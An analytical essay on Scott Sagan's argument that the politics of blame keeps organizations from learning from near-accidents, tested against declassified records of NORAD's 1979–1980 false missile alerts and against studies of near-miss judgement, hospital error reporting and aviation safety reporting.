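# Scott Sagan on the politics of blame and why organizations fail to learn from near-accidents

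## Two theories of accidents and Sagan's argument about blame

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is a study of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces during the Cold War. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, worked from formerly classified military archives. No nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, and no false alarm had started a war, so many officials and scholars concluded that the organizations in charge of the weapons were very good at their work. Sagan asked whether this record was due to skill or luck.

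A count of accidents cannot distinguish a good organization from a lucky one, because both can have none. Sagan looked at near-accidents, events that could have led to serious harm but did not, thanks to a safeguard, some outside factor or chance. They are common in industry. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), mentions a cloud of vapour in Florida that could have wiped out a suburb if it had exploded. It was night, and no cars or trucks were nearby to ignite it.

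A near-accident gives an organization a chance to learn from a failure without suffering an accident. Sagan found that the nuclear commands often failed to learn, partly because of what he called the politics of blame, the way interests inside an organization shape who or what people hold responsible for a failure, and so what they learn from it. An inquiry may find a local cause, meaning one person's mistake or one faulty part, or an organizational cause, which lies in design, rules, budgets, deadlines or oversight. The leaders who have to answer for organizational causes are often the people who commission the inquiry.

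### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sagan framed his study as a test of two bodies of theory. Perrow published the older one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. It is tightly coupled when there is so little slack between the parts that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

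Perrow's book opens with an everyday example. On the morning of a job interview, your coffee pot boils dry and cracks, and in the rush you lock your keys inside the flat. A friend has the spare key. Your neighbour's car has broken down. A labour dispute has stopped the buses, so every taxi is taken. Each failure is trivial and has a backup. But the bus and the taxi only seemed to be separate backups, and this hidden connection is an example of interactive complexity. The interview is at a fixed hour, which leaves no time to find another way, and this is tight coupling.

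A system can have one of these properties without the other. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision later. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Three Mile Island had both properties. According to Perrow, four failures coincided there, three of which had happened before, and the operators could have handled any one of them easily. Together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

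Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, however rare they are. He thought most accidents had simpler causes, either a failed component or a large, avoidable mistake. He included the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* among these. Perrow brought blame into his theory to explain why organizations fail to prevent the accidents they could prevent.

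High-reliability theory began two or three years after Perrow's book, with a group at Berkeley that included the political scientist Todd La Porte, the organizational researcher Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick worked with them. Mathilde Bourrier (2011) writes in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* that the group wanted to explain why some hazardous organizations were doing far better than theory predicted. They studied air traffic control, the power operations of a Californian utility and two nuclear aircraft carriers, and later added the utility's nuclear plant. Over three years, researchers went to sea on the carriers for five to ten days at a time, watching the work and learning the jobs. They found that these organizations shared several features, including technical skill, close attention to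 small problems, authority for the people nearest the danger, and a habit of learning.

Sagan was careful not to make high reliability theory sound naive. In a passage quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*, he wrote that its proponents assume organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties" if leaders design and manage them properly. He then contrasted the two theories point by point. The table lists the four points most relevant to blame.

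| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' priorities | Leaders put safety first and tell everyone so, consistently | Safety competes with output, cost and the interests of groups inside the organization |
| Redundancy (backups and overlapping checks) | Backups can make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Backups add complexity, hide faults and tempt people into more risk |
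| Culture | Shared habits and values let operators respond well without waiting for orders | No culture prepares people for failures that nobody imagined, and strict military discipline fits badly with a democratic society |
| Learning | Organizations learn by trial and error, from near-accidents and from simulations | People deny responsibility, report falsely and rewrite history, so lessons are lost |

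Sagan meant nuclear command to be a hard test for the pessimists, because the conditions for high reliability were most likely to exist there. Everyone knew that an accident would be a catastrophe, for the leaders as much as for anyone else. Money was plentiful, and the military could select its people, drill them constantly and keep them apart from civilian life. If near-accidents kept happening under those conditions and the commands failed to learn from them, a chemical company under pressure from competitors could hardly expect to do better.

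Sagan's test of Perrow's theory is in one respect easier than it looks. Perrow had already placed nuclear weapons and early-warning systems among the most complex and tightly coupled technologies, so on technical grounds his theory gave the most reason to expect trouble there. The test is hard on organizational grounds, because of the money, the discipline and the priority given to safety. Learning is also an organizational matter. Andy Robertson noted in a review of *The Limits of Safety* that Sagan used later events, such as the worldwide American alert of 1973, as benchmarks for what the commands had learned from earlier errors.

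### How blame blocks learning

Sagan granted that the harm accidents cause makes learning important. He then wrote that "the politics of blame, however, make learning very difficult". *Barriers to learning from experience*, a set of training slides by Eric Marsden, takes that sentence as a starting point. The reasoning can be laid out in five steps.

1. *The causes of a near-accident are ambiguous.* Several things went wrong together, and nobody can run the event again with one of them removed. Perrow added that investigators who find conditions A and B at the scene tend to blame A and B. They do not visit the plants that had A and B and no accident, so they can miss a condition C that made the difference.
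2. *The organization usually investigates itself.* Its leaders choose the investigators, set their terms and receive their report. Perrow called such inquiries "interested".
3. *Leaders gain from a finding that clears their designs, rules and budgets, and blaming an operator provides one.* If the operators were at fault, Perrow wrote, the system needs new or better trained operators and can do without an overhaul. At Three Mile Island, investigators blamed the operators for cutting back the emergency cooling water, although their training had told them to do exactly that.
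4. *Operators who expect blame report less.* A front-line operator is the person working the system directly when it fails, such as a technician, pilot or nurse, and is often the only witness to a near-accident. Marsden lists a blame culture first among the possible causes of under-reporting, followed by fear that a report will turn up in a lawsuit or a performance assessment.
5. *The causes therefore remain.* The next crew works with the same design and the same deadlines, and the leaders now hear less about both.

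Only the sentence about the politics of blame is in Sagan's own words. His book treats ambiguity, the protection of interests and false reporting as separate limits on learning, and the chain connecting them is a reconstruction. The reconstruction also uses Perrow's premise about self-investigation, from his general account of accident inquiries, and Marsden's link between expected blame and silence.

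The conclusion in the fifth step is also too strong if it means that nothing changes. After Three Mile Island, the industry started a new training programme, improved its equipment and modified the design of the plants. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, called these steps useful but minor. A blamed operator may really have made a mistake, and retraining may really help. The argument requires only the weaker claim that repairs do not address the problems for which leaders would be held responsible. Blaming a faulty part protects leaders just as well as blaming a person, which is relevant to the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980.

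Sagan named other obstacles that could prevent learning even in an organization where nobody feared blame. One is ambiguity. A bomber that nearly crashes with its weapons aboard may be evidence that the safeguards are weak or that they work, and honest people can disagree about which. False reporting has mundane causes as well as political ones. Marsden mentions clumsy forms, doubt about which events count, bonuses for months without an incident, and the suspicion that nothing will come of a report. Secrecy also blocks learning, because a crew cannot learn from an accident that another command has classified. Perrow, summing up Sagan's contribution, listed bounded rationality alongside group interests. By bounded rationality he meant the limits on what people can notice and work out in an organization where staff come and go and problems are matched with solutions partly at random.

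Blame mixes with other obstacles to learning, such as ambiguity and secrecy, so its share is hard to measure. Ambiguity lets people with a stake in the explanation choose a convenient cause, and secrecy lets them hide the inconvenient one. The shares matter because the remedies differ. Better data would help with ambiguity, and wider circulation of information would help with secrecy. Nick Pidgeon argued in *The Limits to Safety?* (1997) that blame is a political problem that ultimately needs a political solution, and he took examples from the monitoring systems used in aviation. A just culture, in which managers punish recklessness but not honest mistakes that people report, is one proposed solution of this kind. It would do little against what Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs as ordinary because nothing bad has yet followed.

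Sagan reported cover-ups, but his verdict on the military commands was fairly generous. In a passage quoted by Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the problems he had found "were not the product of incompetent organizations". Politicians had asked for weapons that would always work on command and never go off otherwise. He thought this was impossible to guarantee and that the military had come closer to it than anyone should have expected.

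Sincere people can shift blame too. The psychologist James Reason (1997) pointed out that blaming those at the "sharp end" deflects blame from the organization, and that familiar responses to an accident, such as writing another procedure, also relieve anxiety. People who feel helpless before a danger want to see something done. An executive who approved a design may sincerely believe that it is sound and that the technician was careless. Marsden adds that investigators with too little training or time stop at the operator because their inquiry starts there.

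That last case is awkward for Sagan's argument. If hurried investigators would blame the operator even when their leaders had nothing to lose, then leaders' interests do not explain the finding, and an organization could improve its learning with longer inquiries and better training. The argument about blame is useful only if findings vary with what the people who control them stand to lose. An outside board should then find organizational causes more often than an in-house team looking at a similar event, and in-house findings should focus more on local causes as leaders have more to lose.

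### Objections

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* ran a special issue on the debate Sagan had started. La Porte contributed "A Strawman Speaks Up". By Bourrier's account, he denied that the Berkeley work competed with Perrow's theory and described it as a follow-up. His objection had some merit, since Sagan was the first to present the two as rivals and had introduced the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic". Rochlin had worried in print that the phrase "high reliability" suggested a fixed standard the group had never meant, and he thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. The group did not prescribe a way to achieve safety. It had also chosen its cases because they already performed well, and they did not include nuclear weapons commands.

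Perrow did not accept that his views and those of the Berkeley researchers were closely related. He suspected the researchers of "going native", or growing too close to the crews and controllers they lived among to judge them objectively. He also praised Sagan for bringing the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". Sagan titled his own reply "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", which indicates that he thought the argument should move from the design of systems to the interests of the people inside them.

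La Porte's complaint seriously weakens Sagan's attempt to test the two theories against each other. If the Berkeley group claimed only to describe some unusually good organizations, then evidence of safety problems at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, does not refute that claim. The complaint does much less to weaken Sagan's argument about blame, which concerns what happens to information after a failure and does not depend on high reliability theory.

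The dispute over methods is a more serious challenge to Sagan's argument. Perrow and Sagan worked mostly from documents written after the event, whereas the Berkeley group observed ordinary days. Getting close to the people one studies is risky, but so is relying on their documents. If interests shape what an organization writes down about its failures, they also shaped the records Sagan used to look for that effect. He can detect it where two documents disagree or a later file contradicts an earlier report, but not where the convenient story is the only one on record.

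Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues criticized Perrow's theory from an engineering perspective in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), arguing that his categories do not match actual accident rates. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and commercial flying is remarkably safe. Mining ranks low on his chart but has always been dangerous. They attributed the mismatch to Perrow comparing the likelihood of accidents across industries whose hazards have nothing in common, and to his grading whole industries instead of particular designs. They could also cite a footnote in which Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how complex a system was from how often it failed, which would make the theory circular.

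They were equally critical of the other side. They think air traffic control, a favourite example of high reliability, is loosely coupled because engineers designed it that way, with separate sectors and ample distance between aircraft. Its safety may owe as much to that design as to organizational culture.

Perrow's writings contain part of an answer. Leveson and colleagues cite the high accident rates of chemical plants against him because he rated manufacturing as low-risk, but he named chemical plants among the complex and tightly coupled systems, so those rates support his theory. Accidents in mines are mostly failures of single components, which he never called normal accidents. He also argued that a failure becomes a catastrophe only under certain conditions. He cited an American government calculation that 17 releases in the United States over 20 years had the potential for a disaster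 like Bhopal, where thousands died, but the other conditions, such as the wind and a crowded neighbourhood, were missing each time. However, this makes the theory compatible with both very few disasters and many, so accident statistics can hardly test it, and the charge of circularity stands.

Leveson and colleagues dispute the claim that accidents are inevitable in certain industries. Even if they are right about everything, Sagan's argument about blame is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on complexity or tight coupling. It applies wherever a failure has a disputable cause and a leader has something to lose, which can happen in a mine as well as at a missile base. Leveson and colleagues also observe in passing that Sagan's collection of near-misses could show either how lucky the country was or how robust its defences were. This is a bigger problem for him, because he began with that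 question and more near-accidents will not settle it. It would help more to know what the commands changed after each near-accident and whether the same failure recurred.

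## What the nuclear archives show

### The wrong tape

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. From inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, NORAD gathered data from warning satellites and radars and sent its assessments to the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, whose own screens showed the same attack. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, ten fighters took off. The airborne command post from which the president was to direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard. A later Archive posting puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

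The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and officers began to notice the mismatch within about a minute. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter that it took them less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

Pentagon officials told reporters that a NORAD staff member had loaded a training tape into a computer by mistake. They also said, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), that the alert had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. The tape story persisted in later accounts. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes a technician inserting the tape, and on the fortieth anniversary UPI (2019) wrote of a "nearly catastrophic blunder".

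Declassified documents contradict that account. NORAD was testing software on its 427M warning computer system when a simulated Soviet attack somehow passed from the test to the live display. In March 1980, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of work had failed to reproduce the fault. He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

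The tape story was wrong about the operator and, more importantly, left out why NORAD ran tests on a computer connected to the live display. In December 1979 NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer and that their superiors had refused for "lack of funds". That budget decision was an organizational cause, because it meant a single fault could put test data on the warning screens.

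Mentioning the refusal served NORAD's interests because it shifted responsibility to whoever controlled the money. The same officers avoided discussing the link between their computers and a Pentagon-wide command system whose capacity government auditors doubted. Self-interest can therefore lead people in an organization to reveal an organizational cause as well as hide one, depending on who is speaking and who would be held responsible for it.

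In his explanation to Carter, which the White House aide William Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown called the event a "freak incident" and wrote that a new rule had eliminated any possibility of a repeat. The rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Brown did not mention the refused computer, and he may not have known about it.

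Less than four months later, on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice went out as real data. A general was supervising each test, the staff caught both errors quickly, and no forces reacted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two accounts of the second error, both dated the next day. According to one, an operator in Australia was to blame for putting a switch in the wrong position. According to the other, an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, had ordered the wrong position. A week later Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" were in place to prevent another alert like November's.

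### A 46-cent chip

At about 2.26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching the United States, and then 200. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD's displays showed no launches. The Strategic Air Command's screens cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and minutes later displays at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, counts 32 minutes from the first false reading to the end of the emergency conference. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had judged the warning false.

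False numbers had already appeared for about six seconds on 28 May. On 6 June the false attack warning recurred while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained to the Senate how this could happen. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the equipment that prepared these messages turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD had no display showing what it was sending, so its officers could not see that the messages were reporting an attack.

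The Pentagon told the press about the chip, which cost 46 cents. At a hearing in May 1981, its research chief, Richard DeLauer, showed the House Committee on Government Operations a duplicate of the circuit board with the chip marked. "It was a failure of a chip," he said (*Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems*, 1981). Good evidence supported this, since a contractor's analysis and a panel of outside experts had both pointed to the chip. But Brown had told Carter in July 1980 that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* also points out that stray twos do not explain the 9,000 missiles that one command post saw on 28 May.

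The June alert may also be the source of the most famous story about the November alert. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Odom reported 250 missiles, then 2,200, and finally a false alarm. Gates blamed exercise tapes, and in 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979. Other documents point to 3 June 1980. In the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), Odom, who had listened to that alert's conference call, placed it in the early morning. The numbers also fit June better, when screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020. Odom had taken another call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, but his *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) describes that one as a radar report of a single missile off Oregon. Gates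 was retelling Brzezinski's memory and probably combined the exercise tape from November with the telephone call from another alert.

The date matters because the Archive used the call as evidence that officials had misled reporters about how high the November alert went. If Odom phoned Brzezinski in June, the call does not support that claim, and the officials' assurance may have been true.

Nobody accused an operator of causing the June alerts, so Sagan's argument fits the record better as a claim that leaders prefer to blame local causes of any kind. But this broader claim loses one explanation for the failure to learn, because blaming a chip doesn't scare people out of reporting faults. Blaming a chip can block learning only if engineers replace it without changing the design.

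The June 1980 press release that named the chip also announced better error checking to catch similar hardware failures. NORAD then changed the format of the line-check message and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to check NORAD's report against the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting crews. Officials stressed a narrower explanation in public than the diagnosis their engineers worked from, so the politics of blame may have influenced the public explanation more than the repairs.

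A preference for local causes does not need a guilty motive either. Engineers could test the chip that had apparently failed, but they could not test a management structure the same way. Outside investigators had less to lose, so their findings offer some check on this preference. Hart and Goldwater were disturbed that several Air Force commands shared the management of the warning system, but they found no evidence that this had contributed to the June alerts. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, was harsher. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) traced the 427M system's long delays and weak performance to fragmented management and to standard computers that NORAD had been told to use despite its protests. Yet the auditors attributed the false alerts themselves to procedural errors and poor software design. Outsiders found organizational causes more readily than the Pentagon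 did, as Sagan's argument predicts, though mostly for the system's general condition rather than for the false alerts.

The outsiders had interests too. Hart and Goldwater also blamed slow federal purchasing rules for leaving NORAD with obsolete computers. Those rules came from the Brooks Act, and Jack Brooks chaired the House committee that commissioned the GAO report and questioned DeLauer. GAO found no link between the rules and the false alerts. DeLauer first agreed with Brooks on that point, then named the chip as the cause. Both men may well have been right, but blaming the chip also suited them both.

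### What the commands learned

A tape simulating an attack had already caused a false warning on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis. An American radar station was running the test tape just as a satellite came into view, and the operators mistook the combination for a missile launched from Cuba and reported it. They realized their error only when no explosion followed.

Calling the 1979 alert a failure to learn from 1962 is an inference, and a fairly weak one. In the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan's complaint about learning concerns how officials explained the alerts of 1979 and 1980, and the summary does not connect those alerts to 1962. Seventeen years had passed and the equipment was different. The false warnings of the missile crisis also remained almost unknown for many years, so secrecy and forgetting could explain the repetition even if blame played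 no part. The errors of March 1980 are better evidence of a failure to learn, because they happened in the same command, within months, after the Secretary of Defense had promised the president that such a thing could not recur.

In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and the bombs' conventional explosives scattered plutonium over the sea ice. In response, the Strategic Air Command stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert. Sagan was more concerned about the missile-warning radar at Thule, which the bomber had been there to watch. If the bomber had crashed into the radar, NORAD would have lost both at once, much as it would in a Soviet attack. Ending the flights made this less likely, but the command may have done so without recognizing the danger.

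Several facts about 1980 suggest that the commands did learn something. NORAD launched no fighters in June, and the Archive takes this as a sign that it had learned from November. NORAD also got its separate test computer, as part of a new $16 million test centre outside the mountain that began operating in September 1980. Hartinger was already planning it in March, before the June alerts, so the November alert had prompted it. Officials gave the approvals in less than two months, when they normally took 12 to 18. By then the newspapers had reported the alert, Brezhnev had complained and a senator had come to ask questions. Officials might not have released the money after a near-accident that stayed secret.

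Learning was also uneven. The Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft on 6 June, even though everyone had seen the system produce false attack warnings three days earlier. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* later credited NORAD with addressing known problems but found that the false events "have not stopped".

In a November 1979 cable to NATO, the State Department gave a roughly accurate cause, the mistaken transmission of part of a test tape, and did not blame an operator. So officials were able to correct the press version for allies whose confidence they needed. But the department also claimed that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, and Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

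### Luck or good safeguards

Leaders at the time saw these events as a success. Brown told Carter in November 1979 that "the systems worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater wrote of the June events that "the total system worked properly" because people had recognized the error and prevented any irrevocable step. They denied that the country had come close to war.

The case for this interpretation is strong. The warning system used two kinds of sensor, satellites that detected the heat of a launch and radars that tracked the missile, and a false message from a computer could not affect either. Officers were also well used to doubtful signals. They held more than 3,700 routine conferences to assess unusual signals in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Four signals in that period led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up, and nobody had ever called the highest-level conference,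 which would bring in the president.

Sagan replied that the same errors could have had worse results in other circumstances, for example if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if a political crisis had made officers more nervous. He also thought the false warnings were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system. Real events give the first point some support. On 15 March 1980, nine days after the second test-data error, Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. In 1962, during a crisis, a false signal did coincide with a real object in the sky.

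The evidence supports each side on a different question. The safeguards were robust against a single false source, and it would be unfair to attribute that to luck. Nobody knows how they would have coped with computers showing a false attack and a sensor giving an ambiguous reading within the same few minutes. Apart from one morning in 1962, luck has so far prevented that test during the worst weeks of the missile age. Even the human check was slower than Brown's account suggests. On 3 June 1980 the conference moved to a higher level after NORAD had declared the information false, and Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion".

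Sagan overstated one part of his case. He wrote that officials had persuaded themselves the system was foolproof, but Brown warned Carter more than once in 1980 that another malfunction might cause another false alert, though he was confident that people would catch it.

### Motives and missing numbers

Archives are most useful for showing motives, which officials seldom state in public. After the November alert, Brezhnev wrote to Carter and asked what kind of mechanism allowed such incidents, a question about organizational causes. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom urged Brzezinski to send a sharp answer. He feared that the Soviets would otherwise build public support for "a major investigation" and upset NATO's coming decision on new missiles. The reply to Moscow called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs,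 objected to the tone. In his memo, State Department (1979), he wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

Odom's memo is direct evidence that a White House aide wanted to prevent an inquiry. However, his stated reasons were the alliance and the contest with Moscow. He was not protecting anyone's career, so a promise not to punish anyone would not have changed his advice. Leaders who resist an investigation for reasons of state can damage learning as much as those who are protecting themselves.

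The archives are much weaker evidence of how often any of this happens. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. Two years later NORAD's spokesmen estimated that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. The figures probably count different things, and nobody can reconcile them now. The declassified cases are also a skewed sample, because senators, auditors and historians were drawn to alerts that leaked or provoked a Soviet protest. To find out how often leaders settled on a local cause, a researcher would need a list of all the failures, including the unremarkable ones, but NORAD kept no records of false transmissions before June 1980.

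## What experiments and reporting systems in other industries show

Airlines and hospitals keep the kind of records that NORAD lacked, and psychologists can show the same event to different people with one detail changed. These records and experiments help to check whether fear of blame suppresses learning. They also support the rival explanation that people misread near-accidents even when nobody has anything to fear. In *Lessons learned in blood*, Tinsley (2023) wrote that organizations rarely use near-misses to prevent disasters, sometimes because of bad leadership but also because of more basic psychological factors.

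### Misreading without fear

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. In different versions of the story, the manager's mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and their ratings of the manager whose mission failed differed significantly from both. They had no stake in the manager's reputation, so self-interest probably doesn't explain their ratings.

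In a second set of experiments, people who knew of a near-miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The riskier choice might be reasonable if they had lowered it, since each mission that survives is a little evidence that failure is rare. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more precautions against a hazard such as a hurricane if they see a near-miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer if they see it as one that did not happen.

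The experiments make it easier to believe that Harold Brown was sincere when he reassured President Carter about the 1979 false warning. They apply less well to NORAD's staff, who knew something had gone wrong.

If near-misses keep recurring, the misjudgement can become routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart during its launch in January 1986. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the booster rockets, on earlier flights. According to Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* (2006), NASA accepted one such anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged O-rings was normal. The day before the launch, managers decided that the unusual cold was an acceptable risk, despite their engineers' concerns.

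The same thing happened with the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle on every mission. Nobody had hidden these strikes, and the programme manager said of them, "We were comfortable with it." This time a large piece hit the left wing at about 500 miles an hour, and *Columbia* broke up on re-entry 16 days later.

The *Challenger* case suggests that an honest inquiry is not enough to remove the causes of an accident. A presidential commission found an organizational failure behind the 1986 accident, and by 2003 NASA had different people in charge, but Vaughan found the same organizational causes at work in the loss of *Columbia*. Politics was also present, since managers turned down the engineers' request for satellite pictures of the damaged wing. Vaughan's evidence comes from two disasters, so it cannot show how often organizations get used to an anomaly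 that never does any harm.

A shortage of money may also keep organizations from learning, even where no one fears blame. Marcus and Nichols, in *On the Edge*, review an analysis of 74 American nuclear plants from 1980 to 1985, in which low profits preceded a higher number of significant safety events. They advise caution because the analysis had many variables for so few plants. They also found that organizations close to the limits of safety often changed only after a painful public incident, when outsiders demanded it.

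### Why people settle on the operator

Even people who recognize a failure may blame the operator without any political motive. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim (1999) presented 54 undergraduates with an invented accident at a lawnmower factory. A changed assembly line delivers mowers at irregular intervals, so workers have started reaching up the line for the next one. One of them loses his balance, and a mower falls on some delicate instruments. The students rated two remedies, changing the workers and changing their environment. Only 13% thought changing the workers was better.

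They then asked 58 management students to complete a sentence beginning "If only" before choosing a remedy. Of the 27 who wrote about the worker's action, 15 wanted to retrain workers, compared with three of the 23 who wrote about the design of the line. In a further experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 62 undergraduates to complete the sentence about either the worker or the environment. On average, those assigned the worker rated redesign 0.29 points above retraining, while those assigned the environment rated it 1.84 points above. The subject they wrote about therefore influenced how strongly they preferred redesign, although both groups preferred it on average.

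In a standard search for a "root cause," investigators ask much the same "if only" question, so they can settle on the operator as the cause out of habit. Politics can still influence which question they ask.

### Blame and silence in hospitals

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) provides the best-known evidence that blame keeps people quiet, although its result looked wrong at first. Edmondson expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals, where medical investigators had looked for errors over six months by reviewing charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units. Edmondson compared these rates with a staff survey, which 159 of 289 people returned.

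The units that rated their nurse manager more highly had more detected errors. The correlation between error rates and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Edmondson thought this was because staff in these units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely followed the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

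A note to the paper gives the strongest support for this reading. For errors known only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that chart review also found, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. If well-led units had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown it too. But the study covered only eight units, and a direct measure of willingness to report gave a correlation of 0.55, which was also not significant. Edmondson accepted that her data could not separate the errors people made from those they revealed.

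A later study with a larger sample surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals and looked at error reports six months afterward, according to Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*. Relias Media's *Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says* reports that nurses who felt safe admitting a mistake to their supervisor were more likely to report it.

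These studies support the link between expected blame and silence, but they provide little evidence about senior leaders. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine, in *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), that the differences appeared between wards of the same hospital and depended on particular doctors and nurse managers. A ward manager who humiliates a nurse may have no budget or design to protect, yet staff still stop reporting. Sagan's account of leaders' interests is therefore not needed to explain the silence.

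### What a rise in reports means

Edmondson's puzzle affects every reporting system. In a hypothetical hospital ward, staff make 100 errors in the first year and report 10% of them, or 10. A new manager then stops punishing honest mistakes, and in the second year staff make 80 errors and report half, or 40. Reports have quadrupled even though the ward is safer. But 400 errors reported at the old 10% rate would also produce 40 reports, so the count alone doesn't show whether staff have become more candid or the ward has become much more dangerous.

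Researchers have to decide what a low number of reported errors means, and they disagree. Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, studied 1,033 nurses in 78 units and treated fewer reported errors as a benefit of good safety habits and trusted managers. By Edmondson's reasoning, some of those units may just have reported a smaller share of their errors.

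It helps to have a second measure that staff cannot easily withhold. British Airways scanned its aircraft's flight recorders for events outside safe limits, and union representatives kept the crews' names from management. Reason writes in *Engineering a Safety Culture* that the airline's safety reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. This pattern is consistent with growing candour but does not prove it, since the airline's own staff assigned the risk categories and Reason had no comparison airline.

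### Protecting pilots who report

In the United States, pilots can report their own errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes the reporter's identity, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can fine pilots or suspend their licences. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no penalty if the pilot filed a report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

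Pilots filed about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. Reason credits protection from punishment, confidentiality, the separation of collecting reports from disciplining people, quick feedback and an easy form. We cannot tell from these numbers which mattered most. Immunity also gives pilots who broke a rule a selfish reason to report it, especially if they think someone noticed. The system therefore does not depend on pilots being unusually brave or honest, but it may attract more reports of violations than of hazards where no rule was broken.

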